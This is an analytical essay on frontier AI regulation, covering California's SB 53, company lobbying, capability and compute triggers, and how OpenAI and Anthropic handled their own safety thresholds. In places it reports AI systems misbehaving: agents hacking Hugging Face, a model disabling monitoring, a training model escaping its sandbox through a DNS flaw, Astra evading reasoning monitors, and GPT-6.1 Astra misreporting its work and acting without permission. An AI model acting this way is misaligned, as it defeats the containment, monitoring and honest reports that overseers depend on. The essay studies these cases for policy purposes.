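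OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was narrow. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes it as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This covers the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but not a model disabling monitoring inside OpenAI, which the company reported in October, because no third party is involved. It might also leave out the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. In September, Lehane widened the wording to include unauthorised changes to another organisation's systems, and asked that developers promptly notify the organisations affected.

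The same September post endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent checks of AI systems. SB 813 creates a state commission to develop standards for independent assessment of AI, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Anthropic had endorsed both in August. OpenAI endorsed them only hours before Newsom signed them on September 9, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The legislature had already passed them by then, so the endorsement could hardly affect their content. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

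Calvin found OpenAI's later statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

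### Did beliefs about timelines decide it?

Anthropic's remark about Washington is an argument from short timelines. A company that expects powerful AI within a few years has reason to accept an imperfect state law now instead of waiting for Congress, as it could if it expected powerful AI in 2050. Clark had taken such timelines seriously in his newsletter that spring.

But OpenAI's leaders also expected powerful AI soon. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Seven months later, OpenAI asked California to defer to federal and European arrangements. A company's stated timeline is therefore not enough to predict its position on SB 53. OpenAI could consistently have believed that danger was close and that CAISI was better equipped than California to deal with it.

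Timelines may explain more of the later change. By September 2026, Lehane was writing about preparing for recursive self-improvement and argued that waiting too long was now a greater risk than acting imperfectly. Anthropic had said something similar a year before. OpenAI's statements are consistent with two explanations, that it had come to expect advanced AI sooner or that it had lost confidence that Congress would act in time.

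### Cost, competition and a single national rule

Compliance costs were low for both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, because they already published safety frameworks and reports on their models. Costs explain which requirements the companies wanted better than they explain why the two took different sides. Each company asked for rules that would cost its rivals at least as much as itself. Anthropic endorsed disclosure duties that matched its own practice. OpenAI wanted California to recognise agreements it had already made or announced. In 2026, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training, shortly after building such a system at, in its own words, "great cost and delays to frontier research".

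A less cynical reading is that companies know from experience that their own practices are feasible, and that a company that spends heavily on safety is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought government intervention was still necessary because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. Anthropic had made the same argument for SB 53. The argument can be sincere and also serve the company's interests, and readers can't tell from its letters and posts which motive mattered more.

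OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future all said that Congress should set the standard, so a preference for one federal rule explains less of their disagreement than their statements suggest. They differed about what states should do until Congress acted. Leading the Future fought a state legislator who had acted without Congress, while Anthropic backed a state law as a substitute for a federal one. OpenAI moved from Leading the Future's position towards Anthropic's after California passed its law. Once one large state had a law, persuading the others to copy it was probably the easiest way left to get uniform rules.

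Anthropic refused to wait for federal legislation in 2025, but it has since moved toward national uniformity, circulating a draft federal bill that would replace part of what California enacted. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company still believed that Congress should displace state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft was no such standard.

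### Did the Hugging Face attack change OpenAI's mind?

The dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to support the laws. OpenAI praised the laws of all three states, including Illinois's independent audits, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Next Web dates OpenAI's support for SB 53 to the period after Newsom signed it, before any of the incidents had happened. Anthropic endorsed the bill even earlier.

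The attack does explain the August request. OpenAI asked for duties that would have covered what its models had just done, and in July it had not listed monitoring during training among the essential elements of state law. The attack may also have softened OpenAI's view of technical assessments by states. In July, Lehane had told states to leave these assessments to federal experts. Eight weeks later, he still preferred federal assessments, but he supported SB 813 as a way for California to lay the groundwork for them.

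State attorneys general were demanding more transparency, so OpenAI also had an interest in being seen to respond. Supporting a stricter law is a relatively easy way for a company to show that it has learned something. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit offered another cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

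### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to more developers. Newer companies would have to pay for monitoring technology, safety staff and internal committees, and this would slow them down. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, when it argued for fewer state requirements, saying that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

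Lehane answered that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier. He added that large companies currently make their own safety rules, so public standards would take power away from them. Anthropic had likewise praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies.

This is a good answer for SB 53 itself. The legislature raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties before passing the bill, and a company trying to burden smaller rivals would have wanted a lower one. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever they earn, but a company with that budget can afford a compliance department. Kimura's objection is stronger against monitoring during training, which needs expensive computing power and could be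 a real burden for a company just over the threshold. He accepted that such protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

The industry's influence is easier to see in what the laws leave out. California dropped its audit requirement after technology companies opposed it, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. The resulting rules were light enough for Meta to welcome and for OpenAI to recommend to other states. Rules that companies accept are more likely to pass, and some of these companies have since asked for audits. But companies mostly requested stricter duties after they had already adopted the practices, so legislators who rely on such requests will tend to write laws that lag behind leading companies' practices.

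## How does a duty triggered by AI capability work?

Legislators can write a duty in advance that takes effect only when a model crosses a capability threshold, so they don't have to wait for companies to adopt a safeguard before requiring it. Such a law has to specify what to measure, which result crosses the threshold, who decides that a model has crossed it, what the developer must then do, and when the duty ends.

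A duty triggered by AI capability takes the form of an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until it does. A company can make this commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, used the term in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, where he worked through an example.

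### A model that can guide a novice

Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make them, and very few of those people want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give anyone with access the same help.

In the example, a model reaches the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person is assumed to have some education, time and money but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, so a legislature would have to decide that.

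Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both requirements is not allowed to release the model or even keep it.

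The most direct test of whether a model helps novices make a weapon would be to have some try with its help and others without it, but nobody can responsibly run that test. Researchers can approximate it by giving both groups laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, but this takes a lot of time and money. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices over chat. The transcripts show where novices most need help, and researchers can turn those moments into quick automated tests. The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, check whether a model can answer questions about biology and chemistry.

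These cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to give competent advice, and the developer can usually stop testing there. A model that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through practical work. Once every new model passes, the tests no longer provide an early warning, and the developer has to pay for a harder test or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

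Tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. A model may show an ability only when someone rewords the request, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. It may also do well because it has memorised similar questions from its training data. To account for missed abilities, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the threshold is near. A wider buffer gives more warning but causes more false alarms.

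### Who decides, and when does the duty end?

Karnofsky expected companies to make the decision at first, with their boards and outside auditors observing. He thought regulators might be able to write rules based on tested commitments after about two years. SB 53 still lets the company set the threshold and make the decision, which gives developers considerable discretion, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

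A legislature that gave the decision to an agency would still have to say who bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky concedes that testers can probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely. If officials have to prove that a model has the ability, the developer wins every doubtful case. If the developer has to prove that the model lacks it, the duty could end up applying to every frontier model, including harmless ones.

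A law could combine the two kinds of test. Officials would presume that a model that passes the cheap test has crossed the threshold, and the developer could rebut this by paying for the harder test. The developer, which wants to release the model and knows it best, would then bear the cost. An outsider would need to supervise the harder test, though, because the developer would benefit if the model did poorly.

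People who write about triggers say much less about how a duty ends than about how it starts. In Karnofsky's example, the ban on release lifts when the safeguards are ready, but the developer must maintain them for as long as it keeps the model. Better defences elsewhere could eventually make the duty unnecessary. He notes that strict controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make the weapons impractical to produce even with expert advice.

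Karnofsky also allows early voluntary commitments to include an "escape clause", which releases a company if a rival that ignores the commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable in a voluntary commitment, because a careful company that stops alone may achieve little. But a law with the same clause would let the least careful developer anywhere in the world set the standard for all the others. A law that binds every domestic competitor also needs the clause less, although foreign developers would remain a problem.

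*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a government that deleted a dangerous model could probably never prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models because containing them afterwards would be far harder. In his view, a duty that starts only after a test on the finished model would come too late.

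### Five kinds of trigger

Tested capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it is also expensive to measure. The state laws mostly use cheaper conditions.

| Trigger | Cost of checking | How easily a developer can avoid it | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, and possible before training starts | Fairly easily, with methods that need less training | Loosely, and less closely every year |
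| Company revenue | Very low, from the company's accounts | With difficulty, but a rich start-up may have no revenue | Poorly |
| Tested capability | High | By testing badly or not at all | Closely, if the test is good |
| Incident | Low if someone reports it, high if the company hides it | By not looking, or by reading the definition narrowly | Closely, but only once something has gone wrong |
| Calendar date | None | Only by persuading legislators to postpone it | Not at all |

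A developer can stay under a compute threshold through *distillation*, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds two more methods, inference scaling and fine-tuning, the second of which typically takes less than 1 percent of the main training run's compute.

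Even an honest developer may find compute hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, the distinction between training and use could disappear. These questions can be answered, but states could answer them differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the lowest count.

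A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, because finding one would subject them to heavy duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the same companies to discover what their models can do. They also think a law's coverage shouldn't depend on dangerous properties such as a tendency to deceive, because researchers disagree too much about them. They would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, though they want legislators to draft it cautiously.

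An incident is better evidence than a test that a model can do harm in the real world. July's attack on Hugging Face gave officials evidence that no score on a hacking benchmark could have, and fortunately it was not a catastrophe. But a duty that takes effect after an incident is tolerable only if a smaller incident is likely to come before a catastrophic one. That is plausible for cyberattacks but much less certain for pandemics.

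A legislature can combine triggers. A condition that is easy to check, such as a company's size, can determine who has to test models, and the test results can determine who has further duties. Because testing would be mandatory, developers would have much less incentive to stay ignorant of what their models can do. They could still test badly, so somebody would have to set a minimum standard for the tests.

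### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a frontier AI law to cover companies based on how much they spend, regardless of which models they build. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration. A legislature could instead count spending on compute, or combine spending with a model's training compute.

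Part of their case comes from September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to need far more training compute than GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI's annual budget would have been a more reliable sign that it was working at the frontier.

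Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from a company's conduct. A developer may guard an important algorithmic secret badly, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It may also run dozens of small models together, none of them above the compute threshold. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can quickly become risky if the bank manages them badly, whereas a drug manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after selling it. For this reason, American law regulates many financial firms at the level of the whole company but regulates drugs individually.

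This approach would also simplify disclosure. SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified model, so lawyers have to decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and report separately before a decision likely to bring a large increase in capability or risk. These duties would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model.

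A company could try to stay under $1 billion by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. SB 53 similarly includes affiliates in its revenue test. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with few sales.

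Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a laboratory with a budget of $20 million could train a model that helps novices make weapons, a law that covers only billion-dollar companies would not apply to it. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure and still regulating the largest companies, whose models would pose dangers of their own.

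How soon this becomes a problem depends on how quickly it gets cheaper to build a model with a given ability. A spending trigger should need fewer revisions than a compute trigger, because the list of companies able to spend $1 billion a year changes slowly. It is a good way to decide who has to test and report, but it doesn't measure when a model has become dangerous, so a heavier duty would still need a capability trigger.

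### How a compute threshold ages

Researchers measure *algorithmic efficiency* by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 divided by g^t after *t* years, but the threshold in the American state laws stays at 10^26.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after three years |
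|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, then after three years a developer could train a model with the same ability using less than 4 percent of the law's compute threshold. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the developer would need less than half of 1 percent.

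Serious estimates span nearly the full range in the table. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but it relied on only two families of models to estimate how much extra compute helps.

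*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of six each year. The paper comboines the results of 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. In families of models trained by the same recipe, ability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Matching that yearly gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. But the 0.168 comes from three families of Llama models, and using one family at a time gives central estimates between 4 and 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

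Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that study, has since given a higher estimate in an article for Epoch AI. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he suggests that his guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, and its headline figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of those levels.

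The MIRI figure probably overstates scientific progress, since a model trained with little compute may have learned from a larger one whose compute isn't counted. A legislator should take the figure more seriously than a scientist would, because a small company that can copy a dangerous ability from a larger company's model with very little compute of its own stays below the threshold.

The usual estimates may also exaggerate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that save more compute as models get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If so, much of the measured progress happened because companies kept building larger models, and the compute needed to reach a fixed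 ability may not fall as fast. The evidence is thin, because the experiments were tiny and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models. If a law gave researchers a reason to keep training runs small, they might find more methods that suit small models.

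A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company training with 10^26 operations today would use about 10^28 in three years, and models at the old threshold would be ordinary products. The law would then cover many models well behind the frontier and still miss small, efficient ones with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

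*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes two ways to keep a compute threshold current. A regulator can revise it periodically, or the law can adjust it automatically by a formula. A formula avoids the delay of passing another bill, but the legislature would have to choose a rate. After three years, a threshold that fell threefold a year would be eight times as high as one that fell sixfold. The threshold needs to fall no faster than training efficiency improves, and it could fall more slowly if better defences make an ability less dangerous by the time developers can reach it with little compute.

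Lowering the compute threshold works only up to a point, because each reduction brings more developers under the law. Barnett expects that compute rules would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Compute is a reasonable trigger for a few years, but on long timelines a regulator needs the power to replace it. California's Department of Technology doesn't have that power.

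### Enough time to act

A capability trigger doesn't age in this way, because the test measures the ability itself. It can still fail by giving too little warning. Someone has to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, someone has to decide what to do, and the developer has to comply. All three steps together must take less time than AI takes to get from the threshold to the danger:

detection + decision + compliance < lead time

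One way to put numbers on this is METR's *task horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a law sets its threshold at a horizon of 16 hours (two working days) and the danger begins at 128 hours (a little over three working weeks). The 128-hour figure is an assumption, since nobody knows where the danger begins. The horizon would have to double three times to go from 16 to 128 hours.

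The law's lead time therefore depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months. Ho and colleagues report that METR's researchers later saw signs that this had shortened to about four months in 2024. METR (2026) then revised its tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the test alone made progress look faster.

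Suppose also that detection takes three months, the decision takes two and compliance takes six, for a total of 11 months. These figures are invented, but that pace would be quick for a government.

| Doubling time | Lead time from 16 to 128 hours | Time left after an 11-month response | Highest threshold that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 10 months | 43 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 1 month | 19 hours |
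| 89 days | 9 months | 2 months too late | 9 hours |

The same law works comfortably at the slow pace but fails at the fast one. At a four-month doubling time, regulators have 12 months whether a model reaches the 16-hour threshold in 2026 or in 2046. A legislature that writes a capability trigger therefore doesn't need to predict when powerful AI will arrive, but it has to make an assumption about how fast AI will be improving when the trigger is met.

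The last column corrects for a faster pace by setting the threshold lower. This is Karnofsky's buffer expressed in months. A threshold of 9 hours would have been safe at all three speeds, but at a seven-month doubling time, the developer would be subject to the duty for more than two years before the assumed danger point, and forever if AI stopped improving before reaching it.

A broader set of benchmarks supports the middle row. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By their conversion from points to task horizons, horizons double three times in about 12 months, with a range of 10 to 15 months across that interval. The pace could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

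A speed-up during the response would be more dangerous. METR's investigators at Anthropic concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, and a summary by Globaia adds that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If task horizons grew faster by a factor of 1.3, 2 or 3, a 12-month lead time would shrink to about 9, 6 or 4 months, all too short for the 11-month response. This calculation applies one company's improvement on well-specified tasks to the whole frontier, so it illustrates how little margin the law has and is not a forecast.

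Regulators may also be slow to notice a speed-up in AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of its pace and found that their method usually needed two or three months to detect the change, even with fairly good data. When there was no speed-up, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. A law that used it as a trigger would produce many false alarms.

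Detecting that a single model has crossed a threshold should be easier, but the public measurements are incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of METR's limited capacity, results may appear some time after a model's release and some models may not be measured. It covers public models, but a developer may have been using a more capable one internally for months. California's abandoned requirement that developers report a crossed threshold within 15 days would have removed most of this delay, at least when a developer's own tests detected the crossing.

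Compliance is probably the longest of the three steps, and much of it can happen before the trigger is met. Karnofsky sees this as one of the main benefits of an if-then commitment, because a company that knows which safeguards it will need can start hiring and building years ahead. If Alder, the imaginary developer described earlier, already had strong security ready to switch on, compliance might take one month instead of six, and the total response would fall from 11 months to 6. Even an 89-day doubling time would then leave almost three months to spare.

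Preparation doesn't help if the danger begins much earlier than the law assumes. If it begins at 64 hours instead of 128, the lead time shrinks by one doubling period, to 14, 8 or 6 months. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass a point of no return, and he would restrain models that can accelerate AI research even if they can't directly cause a catastrophe. That is a reason to set the threshold low, although people who consider such a catastrophe unlikely will see the extra years of burden as a loss.

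People with long timelines can't assume they will have more warning. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2050 may believe progress will be slow and steady until then. Another may give the same date because she expects decades of disappointment, followed by a breakthrough and very rapid improvement. She would need as low a threshold and as quick a response as someone who expects the same rapid improvement next year.

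## What happened when companies reached their own capability thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have written capability triggers into their voluntary safety frameworks. Since May 2025, several of their models have reached a threshold, or come close enough for the company to act as if they had. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company frameworks share a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the right safeguards are ready.

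These episodes are the best available trial of how a legal trigger would work, but an easy one, because each company wrote its own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and chose the response.

### Anthropic acts before it is certain

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models were at ASL-2. Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse, and security meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

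According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the higher level of safeguards applied if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 under the second condition when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, because it still didn't know whether the model needed those safeguards. Testers had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic released the accompanying model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

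The rule put the burden of proof on the developer, so a doubtful result led to more safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company also began work on the safeguards early, when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The safeguards were ready on the day of release, whereas compliance took six months in the earlier example of an 11-month response to a trigger.

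But ASL-3 allowed Anthropic to release the model. The case is good evidence that a company will adopt safeguards it has already built, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been a year from completion.

### OpenAI's first "High" ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

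In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the tools people already had, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching this level and described the safeguards it was preparing. This gave the public about a month's notice before OpenAI first applied the rating in July, to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer.

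OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A model qualifies if it can automate either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it "treated as" High, which again suggests that the company acted without waiting for proof. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards the rating required.

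### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

A *zero-day exploit* is an attack through a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find such flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's instruction for this level was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

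In June 2026, this level still seemed some way off. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and build parts of an exploit, but could not complete an attack by itself in OpenAI's tests. About two weeks later, agents running on Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. The unreleased model may have done the hardest part, and Hugging Face may have been less well defended than the test targets. Even so, a regulator relying on the June result would have had very little time to reconsider.

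On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a different model, Astra, had done so well in tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

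OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra had encountered some of these flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then got in by using a different one it remembered.

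OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The rating is well supported, and OpenAI was right to add safeguards before it had all this evidence. It needed only a reasonable suspicion to start the precautions but much more evidence to confirm the rating, which would be a good design for a law too.

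OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development only loosely, continuing some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. The instruction's wording allows OpenAI to argue that the reason for a halt no longer applied because it had now specified what a Critical model needed. But in 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. OpenAI was therefore still deciding how safe a Critical model had to be while it assessed whether Astra was safe enough.

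OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and that it added further filters in case the refusals failed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these precautions could mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks.

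OpenAI concluded that these safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. One safeguard was monitoring the model's written reasoning, but *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. A cautious regulator might still have allowed the release, since Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests. But the regulator would have had less to gain from the release than OpenAI did.

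### Which pauses came from a threshold?

OpenAI interrupted its work several times between July and October 2026, but only some of the interruptions were related to a capability threshold.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | From August 7 until each project complied | Astra's possible Critical rating |
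| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 | Both |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A model's escape onto the internet |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | Poor results in safety tests |

OpenAI's account of why it slowed down in August is a little unclear. In its August 18 post, it cited both the attack and Astra's abilities, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it denied responding solely to the attack. But in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it paused for two weeks after the attack to secure its training systems. The threshold more clearly caused the narrower pause in work on Astra.

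These pauses had no fixed end date and lasted until the work met a standard. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". That is a better rule than a fixed number of weeks, provided that someone other than the waiting staff checks whether the work is ready. It was also expensive, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

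The September pause began with another escape. On September 20, a research model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It used a mistake it had found in the settings of a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

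OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI says it now has a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that output also stops if the system breaks down.

No threshold could have caused the September pause, because Astra had already reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for cybersecurity. The next model could be far better at hacking without crossing another threshold. If timelines are short, a law with only two or three levels would have the same problem within a few years, unless someone had the power to add another level.

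GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased for a different reason. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (InfoCity, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor, started tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI still plans to use the model as a basis for further training.

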